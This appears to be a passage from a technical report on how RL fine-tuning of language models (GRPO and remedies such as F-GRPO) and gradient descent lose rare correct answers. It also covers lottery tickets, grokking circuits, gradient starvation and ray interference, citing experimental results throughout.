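The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered the success rate for one or two attempts. In a final run on about 11,000 theorems, the best version raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F, a standard test, it raised pass@128 only from 49.2% to 50.6%, slightly below the 51.2% that DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version reached.

### When several answers are equally correct

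Suppose a model has to prove that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. It gives a proof by induction 40% of the time and a proof that pairs up the numbers 10% of the time, and it fails in the other half of its attempts. Both proofs earn a reward of 1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO will tend to eliminate the pairing proof, in four steps:

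1. **Indifference.** The objective is the total probability of all correct answers. A model that always uses induction, one that always uses pairing, and any mixture of the two all reach the maximum of 1.
2. **Sampling bias.** Among 32 attempts, the model gives about 12.8 induction proofs and 3.2 pairing proofs.
3. **Amplification.** All correct attempts have the same advantage, so the induction proof gets about four times as much total reinforcement. This raises its share further.
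4. **Loss of signal.** Once an answer's probability is far below one over the group size, it seldom appears, and it loses probability whenever training raises other answers.

In the simplest case, every answer has its own adjustable score and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in the log ratio of two correct answers is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right] = \eta\,A^{+}K\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

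where η is the learning rate, $A^+$ the advantage of a correct attempt and $K$ the group size. The more likely answer gains on the other, and as the gap between their probabilities widens, it gains faster. The formula treats $A^+$ as fixed. Under GRPO the drift weakens as the model approaches perfection, because a group with no failures produces no update.

The same calculation shows how a rare proof can lose probability even when the model samples it and the verifier accepts it. Suppose a group contains 13 induction proofs, one correct proof of a third kind with a probability of 0.001, and 18 different wrong answers, each very unlikely. If each correct attempt adds one unit to its answer's score, the rare proof gains one unit. But induction has a probability of 0.4 and gains 13 units, so the probability-weighted average score rises by about 0.4 × 13 = 5.2 units. The rare proof's probability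 falls because its score rises by less than the average. This may explain part of the rank bias in the Lean experiment, although real answers share parameters and don't have separate scores.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach a different conclusion about GRPO. In their model, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers does not drift systematically. They find the winner-takes-all pattern in STaR, an earlier method that trains a model to imitate its own correct answers. The two papers disagree because they model learning differently. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the replicator equation, under which all correct answers grow at the same relative rate. Lochab and colleagues use gradient steps on the scores, which favour answers that are already likely, just as they made recovery slow for suppressed experts.

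Both descriptions still predict a loss of variety. Under the replicator equation, random differences between groups move the ratio up and down until one answer or a few remain. With no other influence, each correct answer's chance of winning equals its share of the correct probability, so pairing would win one time in five. Under gradient steps on scores, the leading answer wins more often than its share. In an experiment by Lochab and colleagues, a model that started with equal probabilities for three correct answers also settled on one of them, determined by chance. They compare this with Pólya's urn, but the urn usually settles on a mixture of colours. A model with a fixed learning rate keeps taking steps large enough to lose one answer after another.

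A model that always uses induction is as accurate on this problem as one that knows several proofs. The cost appears when conditions change. Lochab and colleagues prove that if some correct answers later stop working, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has the best worst case. Their training objective therefore rewards an even spread directly:

$$L = \ln Z - \tau\,D(u\,\|\,q)$$

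Here $Z$ is the total probability of correct answers, $q$ is how the model divides that probability among them, $u$ is an even division, and τ sets the weight given to evenness. The method gives more of the group's positive reinforcement to correct attempts that the model was unlikely to make. If τ is 0.5 and one of two correct attempts was nine times as likely as the other, the more likely one gets 30% of the reinforcement and the other gets 70%, whereas GRPO would give each 50%.

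Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems. The new objective raised the average pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO. Average success on a single attempt fell by 2.0 points for the smallest model and hardly changed for the other two. The largest single gain was 13.3 points, or four problems out of 30, on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition.

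### A better answer that the model seldom tries

The argument about crowding out does not apply to a problem with only one correct answer. If that answer has a probability of 0.001, about 97% of groups contain only failures. Every advantage is then zero, so GRPO makes no update and the answer keeps its probability. In the other 3%, a single success gets an advantage of 5.57. The answer's probability therefore rises in expectation, and nothing in the training on this problem lowers it. However, the first success takes about 32 groups on average, so in a run that visits each problem only once, most such answers are never sampled or reinforced.

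Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic problems, with attempts in groups of four. In 69% of groups, the attempts were all right or all wrong, so there was no signal to learn from. That share is higher than one would expect from the average success rate, because problems differ in difficulty. If a model had a 50% chance on every problem, only 12.5% of its groups would lack a signal. A model that always solved half of the problems and never solved the rest would have the same average, but all of its groups would lack a signal.

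Nie and colleagues replaced the comparison within the group with a fixed advantage of +1 for a right attempt and −1 for a wrong one. A group of failures then lowers the probability of the wrong answers the model gave, which leaves more for every other answer it might have written, not just the right one. Final accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the usual method. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar earlier finding, in which training only by penalising wrong attempts improved results for any number of attempts, while training only by rewarding correct ones reduced diversity.

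#### Committing to the worse answer

A rare answer is more likely to be lost when a common but worse one also earns some reward. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies this in a learner that chooses repeatedly among a few actions with fixed, positive rewards. The learner samples one action at a time and divides the reward by the action's probability. This makes its reward estimates correct on average, because rarer actions count for more when they occur.

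Ordinary gradient steps change the sampled action's score by $\eta r(1-\pi)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $r$ is the action's reward and $\pi$ is its probability, so the steps shrink as one action comes to dominate. The natural gradient, which resembles the replicator equation, changes the score by $\eta r/\pi$, so its steps don't shrink. It finds the best action much faster when the learner has exact information about all rewards, but when the learner has to rely on samples, it can settle permanently on any action, including the worst.

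Suppose the better action has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, the other has a reward of 0.5, and η is 0.1. Under the natural gradient, each choice of the worse action multiplies the odds against the better one by about 1.05. The probability of trying the better action shrinks so fast that the learner never tries it in about 81% of runs. If the learner does try it once, the estimated reward is 1/0.01 = 100, and the better action takes over almost immediately. Under ordinary gradient steps, the learner has a 99.9% chance of trying the better action within 1,000 rounds, but a single success multiplies its odds by only 1.22. On the average path, the two actions become equally likely after about 1,100 rounds.

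Mei and colleagues explain the difference by the committal rate, which is how fast an action's probability would approach 1 if the learner sampled only that action. Under ordinary gradient steps, the total probability of the other actions falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds. The sum of $1/t$ grows without limit, so the learner is certain to try another action eventually. Under the natural gradient, the remaining probability falls exponentially and its sum is finite, so there is a positive chance that the learner never tries another action.

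They prove that a broad class of learners cannot both be certain of finding the best action and have a chance of converging faster than $1/t$, unless they have outside information about which action is best. One way around this is to run a fast method several times and keep the best result. In the example, 22 independent runs would cut the chance that none of them ever tries the better action to about 1%.

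Later work strengthened the case for ordinary gradient steps. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, proved that with a constant step size, no action's probability falls faster than $1/t$, so the learner samples every action infinitely often and converges on the best one. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate. These guarantees are of little use for a language model, which has so many possible answers that convergence may take far longer than any training run.

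GRPO descends from a method that researchers often interpret as a form of natural gradient, but it avoids this problem when a verifier marks answers strictly right or wrong, because a wrong answer then never earns a positive advantage. Partial credit makes it possible for a wrong answer to earn one. For example, if four failed attempts score −2, −2, −2 and −1, the group average is −1.75, so GRPO reinforces the last attempt even though it is wrong. Garg and colleagues prevent this by never letting the baseline fall below the lowest score that counts as correct. The models they trained this way on programming tasks outperformed GRPO-trained models on mathematics, and those they trained on mathematics did better on programming.

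### How many attempts per problem

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare answer, but small groups can also protect it, because they often produce no update at all. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated the probability that a group produces an update but contains no example of a particular rare correct answer. If the model succeeds with total probability μ, of which the rare answer accounts for τ, and the group has $N$ attempts, this probability is

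$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the probability that the rare answer does not appear. The other two terms remove the groups in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. The second column of the table applies the formula to a problem with μ = 50% and τ = 5%. The other columns give average results on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-7B, which Plyusov and colleagues trained with GRPO using different group sizes.

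| Attempts per group | Updates that miss the rare answer (example) | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 71% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 66% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 44% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 19% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Success with 256 attempts was lowest at a group size of 8, while success with one attempt rose steadily. Plyusov and colleagues also tracked correct solutions that the starting model had rarely given, and these lost the most probability at group sizes of 8 and 16. The formula describes one update on one problem, so it can explain why the middle sizes do worst but can't predict exactly which size will be worst.

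F-GRPO reduces the influence of problems that the model already solves often. It multiplies every advantage in a group by

$$g = (1-X/N)^{\gamma}$$

where $X$ is the number of correct attempts and γ is usually 0.5. In a group of eight, $g$ is 0.94 if one attempt is right and 0.35 if seven are. With groups of eight, this raised success with 256 attempts to 70.3%, about the same as ordinary GRPO with groups of 32, which needs four times as many attempts. It improved this measure in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods, by an average of 3.9 points.

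Plyusov and colleagues also compared standard GRPO with F-GRPO on mazes for which they accepted only one path. Standard GRPO solved 67% to 77% of the mazes with 256 attempts, depending on group size, and F-GRPO with γ at 0.5 solved 76% to 97%. Competition between correct answers could not have caused the difference, because each maze had only one. Training on some mazes must have made the correct path less likely in others. An answer can therefore lose probability even when the groups for its own problem produce no update, because all problems share the same parameters.

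#### Comparing the remedies

Plyusov and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, using groups of eight. Their test of other subjects included science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following.

| Training | Mathematics, 1 attempt | Mathematics, 256 attempts | Other subjects, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO with a lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% | 57.9% |
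| GRPO with a penalty for leaving the starting model | 37.2% | 72.0% | 60.0% |
| Unlikeliness reward | 37.1% | 69.1% | 61.7% |
| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7% | 73.8% | 68.3% |

Differential smoothing, a method by Gai and colleagues, preserved the most variety, while F-GRPO had the best single-attempt result in mathematics. Learning more slowly recovered most of the performance GRPO had lost in mathematics with 256 attempts, so much of that loss may come from the size of the updates. Slower learning helped far less in other subjects, where F-GRPO's advantage is clearer.

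Lochab and colleagues also tested F-GRPO, and their own uniform-correct objective had a higher average pass@64 for all three models, by 0.9 to 2.1 points. Each method beat the rival tested in its inventors' own experiments, so small differences between the methods deserve little weight. The uniform-correct objective and the unlikeliness reward can raise the probability of a rare answer only when it appears in the group. F-GRPO can help even when the answer is absent, but only by limiting the damage from updates on other, easier problems. None of the three makes the model produce answers it would otherwise almost never write.

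### Does training find new answers?

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning with a verifier mostly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find. In their tests, trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the hundreds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated.

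Some newer evidence supports Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 at least once in 64 random attempts at each. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yang compared 20 published models with their starting models. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more consistently. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and the difference held up for only 3.5% of them after resampling or a closer reading of the answers.

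All 20 starting models in Yang's study had already learned to reason at length, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. Training can add more when the starting model is weaker at the task. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications of what a program should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model didn't, and missed only one that the starting model solved. The gap between their success rates narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, but the trained model had little room to improve because by then it had solved over 96% of the problems. Model size may matter too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that on AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter starting model eventually caught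 up with its trained version, while a 32-billion-parameter one never did.

A model can fail 256 times on a problem that it is capable of solving. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1% on each attempt, the model has a 77% chance of missing it in all 256. The starting model may therefore have been able to solve some of the 33 problems in *AuXSpec* with more attempts. But when a system trains on 32 attempts at a time, each set has only about a 3% chance of including an answer this rare.

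*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains in its summary of the dispute that on-policy training can't reinforce an answer with zero probability. However, a softmax gives every possible text some probability, so the practical question is how an answer that the model would almost never write can become common enough to be sampled.

A model can become more likely to find a rare correct solution by practicing its steps on easier problems. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model has a 25% chance of getting each one right. It then has about a one in a million chance of producing the whole solution. If practice raises the chance for each step to 50%, the chance for the whole solution rises to about one in a thousand, and 32 attempts have a 3% chance of including it. At 90% per step, more than a third of attempts succeed. The trained model would then be solving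 a problem that the starting model almost never solved, without having learned any new steps. This would fit Yang's finding that nine out of ten new steps in a sample from trained models also appeared in the starting models' attempts.

The same arithmetic suggests why longer training and a well-chosen order of problems might help. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reported that after prolonged training a model could solve some problems that the starting model had failed despite extensive sampling. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when training continued for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that the problems most in need of new reasoning give standard training no signal. It reports that a curriculum, a planned sequence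 of training problems, can expand the set of problems a model can solve, even when it is allowed many attempts at each.

Another approach, helping the model with hard problems, has had limited success so far. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved and supplied the physical set-up of each problem in one of five ways. None of the five clearly beat plain reinforcement learning when the model was tested on new problems without help. Success on a problem rose only after the model had produced a correct solution to it at least once.

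## Subnetworks that compete inside one network

Unlike a group of traders, hypotheses, experts or answers, an ordinary neural network has no clear divisions. Every input passes through all of its parameters. It can have components in this report's sense only if some parts of it do separate jobs and gain or lose influence separately. The best-known reason to think that some parts do is the lottery ticket hypothesis.

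### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for small subnetworks that could have learned a task without the rest of the network. Their method has four steps:

1. Give a network random starting parameters and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a share of the connections, choosing those whose parameters ended up closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining parameters to their saved starting values and train what is left.

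Frankle and Carbin repeated this many times, usually removing about 20% of the remaining connections each time. In a network with 266,000 parameters that recognised handwritten digits, the subnetwork with 21% of the connections learned faster than the full network, reaching its lowest validation loss 38% sooner. Performance fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the connections were left. With new random starting values, the 21% subnetwork took 2.5 times as long as it had with its original ones and was half a percentage point less accurate. Frankle and Carbin called such subnetworks winning tickets because their starting values had been lucky.

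This shows that winning tickets exist, but not that ordinary training works by selecting them, which Frankle and Carbin call an "untested conjecture". Their method finds a ticket only after training the whole network, so it can't show that the ticket was doing better than other subnetworks during training. The existence of a ticket is also weak evidence because there are so many candidates: a network with 266,000 connections has more than 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ subnetworks. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes earlier proofs that a large enough random network contains, without any training, a subnetwork that approximates any given target network. That includes targets that give wrong answers.

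The claim also needed a correction for larger networks. According to *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025), the method finds no tickets in deeper models unless researchers reset the parameters to values from slightly after the start of training. Frankle's thesis, also called *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, accordingly claims only that trainable subnetworks exist "from an early point in training". The later reset may be needed because early training is sensitive to chance. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) measures this sensitivity by training two copies of a network from the same point with different random noise, then checking whether the error rises on the straight line between the two results. *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2021) reports that when the training method is stable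 by this measure, resetting to the original starting values works even for large networks.

### One model or many hypotheses?

If training mostly selected among tickets, a large network would resemble a Bayesian mixture, and a subnetwork might gain influence by changing the data, as the hypothesis with the false safety warning did. In a simplified picture, each neuron in the second-to-last layer carries one ticket's answer, and training sets how much the network's output depends on each neuron.

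One objection to the idea that subnetworks compete is that gradient descent adjusts a single model, without listing or scoring separate hypotheses. Subnetworks also share connections, so strengthening one changes others, and there may be no way to divide the output's influence among them. And on a fixed training set, no subnetwork can benefit from changing the data.

Even if the parts were separate, gradient descent would not treat them as Bayes' rule does. Suppose the network's score for an input $x$ is a sum over parts, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i f_i(x)$, and the correct label $y$ is +1 or −1. Under the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, a gradient step changes $w_i$ in proportion to

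$$y\,f_i(x)\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y f(x)}}$$

The first factor is positive if part $i$ points to the right answer. The second is the probability that the whole network still assigns to the wrong answer. Because of this second factor, gradient descent trains a part only to the extent that the whole network is still wrong, whereas Bayes' rule shifts the odds between two hypotheses according to the difference between their own losses, whatever the rest of the mixture predicts.

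A weaker version of the ticket idea fits gradient descent better. If a very large network's parameters hardly move during training, its output is nearly a linear function of them. Training can then combine responses that were present from the start, even if no single neuron gave the right one. The discussion of *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis* considers this version, in which the tickets are no longer subnetworks. It is unclear how far this version applies when the parameters move a lot.

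So it seems best to justify the description "competing parts" case by case. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for a small arithmetic problem.

### Grokking

A network that gets every training example right but fails on new ones sometimes suddenly gets the new ones right as well after much more training, which is called grokking. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studied it in small transformers that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In one run, the network was right on all its training sums by step 200. Its loss on other sums began to fall only around step 3,500, and it generalised well by step 6,000.

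Varma and colleagues explain this by two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorises the training sums. The other represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, which works for any sum. Both give the right answers in training, so the training data can't favour the general circuit for its accuracy on new sums. Weight decay can. This is a penalty on the size of the parameters $\theta$ (the "weights" in its name), and it makes the total loss

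$$L = L_{\text{log}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

With enough training data, the general circuit needs smaller parameters than the memorising circuit to produce an equally confident answer, so Varma and colleagues call it more efficient. The general circuit is slower to learn, so the memorising circuit dominates at first. After that, the network can still lower its total loss by relying more on the general circuit and less on the memorising one.

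They confirmed that these ingredients are sufficient by simulating two fixed lookup tables, each with an adjustable multiplier. The starting values made the general table's multiplier grow about 40,000 times more slowly at first than the memorising table's. It began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, after which the general table largely replaced the memorising one. There was no delay when both multipliers learned at the same speed, and the general table's multiplier never grew when that table was less efficient.

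The simulation's assumptions also determine whether the losing circuit survives. A multiplier of $w$ requires parameters of size $w^{1/\kappa}P$, where $P$ is the circuit's cost and κ is larger for deeper networks. If the circuits use separate parameters and κ is below 2, the smallest penalty for a given total output has

$$\frac{w_{\text{gen}}}{w_{\text{mem}}}=\left(\frac{P_{\text{mem}}}{P_{\text{gen}}}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

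The simulation used κ = 1.2 and made memorising half as efficient. The memorising circuit survives with 11% of the influence, outweighed 8 to 1. If κ is 2 or more, the best solution drops it completely.

#### When the general circuit loses

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit needs larger parameters for every extra example, while the general circuit does not. Below some critical number of examples, the memorising circuit should therefore be more efficient and should replace the general circuit, even if the general circuit was already dominant.

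Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on all 12,769 sums, then continuing the training on only a small subset. The networks saw no new or misleading examples, and they still answered the sums in the subset correctly. But when the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. This critical size hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicted. Near the critical size, the two circuits can also share the output. At least 6 of 200 networks trained there from scratch finished with middling accuracy on new sums.

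Accuracy also depends on where training starts. Networks that began with the general circuit reached about 70% accuracy on subsets of 800 to 1,000 sums, while one that began with random parameters reached it with about 2,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call a single critical size an oversimplification. They also acknowledge that grokking can happen without weight decay, though more slowly, and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect.

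#### Later tests

The circuit account has held up fairly well for modular arithmetic, but less well as a general theory of grokking. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared 384 configurations of a simpler kind of network. Doubling the data cut the time to generalisation by about three quarters, and doubling weight decay cut it by about a third, both of which fit the account.

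*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same angle-adding method in circuits that ranged from a few neurons to nearly all of them. Circuit size depended much more on the learning rule than on the random seed, which sets the starting values.

Other studies get the delay without competition between two circuits. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduced a late, abrupt improvement on new data in a linear model that could not memorise its training data. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) found that general solutions occupy much more of the parameter space than memorising ones, so training might drift into them simply because there are more of them. In networks trained to carry out algorithms, *MINAR* (2026) found that the extra parameters present early on were a necessary part of the general circuit, and that regularisation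 trimmed this circuit rather than removing a competing one.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests this more directly in language models. For a while early in training, the models did worse than chance on a task in which copying a repeated name was harmful. The copying mechanism was already strong, but the mechanism that suppresses it was still weak. Ordinary training later strengthened this useful mechanism. When the researchers gave an early model the mature model's suppression parameters, its behaviour moved part of the way towards the mature model's.

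### Gradient starvation

In other cases, a part that learns quickly takes away the training signal for the rest. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). It happens because the second factor in the gradient above shrinks as the whole network becomes confident and correct.

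Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of ferries from photographs of lorries. In the training set, ferries always have water behind them and lorries always have a road, so background and shape both predict the label perfectly. But the background gives a signal five times as strong. If both multipliers start at zero, they grow in the ratio 5 to 1, and the contributions to the score, which are multiplier times signal, grow in the ratio 25 to 1. The total score for the right answer, $m$, follows

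$$\frac{dm}{dt}=\frac{26}{1+e^{m}}$$

After 1,000 units of time, $m$ is about 10.2, of which shape contributes only 0.39. Without the background, shape would have reached 6.9 in the same time. As a result, when the network is shown a ferry against a plain wall, it gives the right answer a probability of 60% instead of 99.9%. Training never penalized shape, but by the time $m$ reached 5, the training signal from each photograph had fallen to about 1/75 of its original size.

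Weight decay doesn't help here, because the solution with the smallest parameters also has the multipliers in the ratio 5 to 1. Weight decay favours whatever produces a confident answer with the smallest parameters. In the arithmetic problem that was the general circuit, but here it is the background. Bayes' rule would not have changed the odds between a shape hypothesis and an equally accurate background hypothesis.

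Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for very wide networks with two interacting features. Strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also tested it on images of digits with artificial colours. They changed a quarter of the labels at random, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right, while one trained on grey images got 73.0%, which shows that the shapes were learnable. Because colour was the more accurate feature in training, scoring each feature separately on the training data would also have favoured it.

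Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. The penalty keeps the network from becoming so confident that its examples stop giving a training signal. This raised test accuracy on the coloured digits to 68.4%, although they used the test data to choose the penalty's strength. On celebrity photographs, where blond men made up less than 1% of the training set, it raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 40% to 83% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

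*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that this theory defines starvation by the final response and doesn't show gradients shrinking during training. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) measured gradients in a network that combined several kinds of data. When the parts of the network shared a single loss, the part for the dominant kind of data quickly reduced it, and the weaker part's gradient shrank early. Adding separate training objectives kept the weaker part learning.

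Starvation is less complete when the shortcut sometimes fails, because its failures produce large gradients. In another experiment with coloured digits, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that large updates repeatedly reset neurons' growing reliance on colour, presumably after images with misleading colours. Neurons that relied mainly on the digit itself nearly always kept doing so.

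A feature with little influence may also decay. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trained small networks to suppress one of 16 outputs, then trained only the other 15. The size of the suppressed feature's internal representation fell from 0.20 to 0.0025 in 5,000 steps, though some information about the feature survived. Setting the feature's input to zero during those steps kept the size at 0.20, so the decay probably happened because the feature disturbed the outputs still in training. A feature inside a network can therefore lose accuracy while it has little influence, unlike a fixed hypothesis.

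### When skill determines the data

The examples so far used fixed training data. In reinforcement learning, a learner's current skill also affects what it learns next, because it earns rewards only for good actions that it tries. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that, as a result, a small early lead in learning one component of a task can delay learning the others for a very long time.

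Their simplest example is equivalent to a robot that should send red parcels left and blue parcels right, and earns a reward of 1 for each correct choice. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be its chances of getting red and blue parcels right. One of the robot's parameters is a general tendency to go left or right, whatever the colour. Learning to send red parcels left therefore makes it slightly worse at blue ones. With small steps, the two skills follow

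$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=u_1\,(2u_1-u_2),\qquad \frac{dJ_2}{dt}=u_2\,(2u_2-u_1),\qquad u_k=J_k(1-J_k)$$

In $u_k$, the factor $1-J_k$ is the room left for improvement. The factor $J_k$ appears because the robot must choose the right direction before it can learn from the reward. A skill gets worse whenever its $u$ is less than half the other skill's.

Suppose the robot starts with a 5% chance of being right on red parcels and 20% on blue ones. In a numerical solution of the equations, its chance on blue parcels passes 50% after about 4 units of time. Its chance on red parcels falls below 1% before recovering, and takes roughly 150 units to reach 50%, compared with about 12 if the robot had trained on red parcels alone.

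For most of that time, overall performance hardly changes. Schaul and colleagues located these plateaus on the line where $J_1+J_2=1$. There, total performance improves at a rate of $2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2$, the same factor that delayed suppressed experts under soft routing, so progress almost stops when the weaker skill is close to zero. The weaker skill eventually recovers in this model, but someone who stopped training after 100 units would probably conclude the robot couldn't learn it.

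The long plateaus need both interference and feedback. Schaul and colleagues removed them by giving each skill separate parameters, by having the robot choose at random while it collected data, or by telling it the right answers. In the last case, red improves from the start and passes 50% in just over 3 units. With eight skills and both interference and feedback, the learner typically acquired the later skills one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

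#### Interference in language models

Schaul and colleagues studied small artificial problems, but language models showed similar behaviour in recent experiments. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a verifier. As training went on, learning from one batch increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to other problems.

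Nguyen and colleagues also observed an accurate method fall out of use. The Qwen2.5-Math models solved some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Language worked better on the training problems, and the smaller model gradually stopped using code, even though code had been more accurate on Minerva, a separate test of science problems. The larger model's success rate on Minerva with 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. The researchers then trained only on problems that the model's most likely answer got wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting earlier solutions. This raised the rate to 71.7%, with slightly better single-attempt accuracy than ordinary training.

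Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested interference more directly in *POPE*, using problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts. Adding easier problems to the training set helped at first, but performance on the hard ones then levelled off lower than with training on hard problems alone. In an experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning of the hard one, while a closely related, equally easy problem did much less harm. Practice on easier problems may therefore help a model combine steps into a rare solution only if the easy and hard problems have enough in common.

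Both studies show competition between skills, but neither identified subnetworks responsible for the interference, so they don't show that separate parts of the network compete. Qu and colleagues improved the weaker skill by giving the model the opening of a human solution to each hard problem and letting it finish, while also training it on the same problems without help. The model could then earn some reward on problems where it had earned none, and it learned to solve more of them unaided, even when training also included easy problems.
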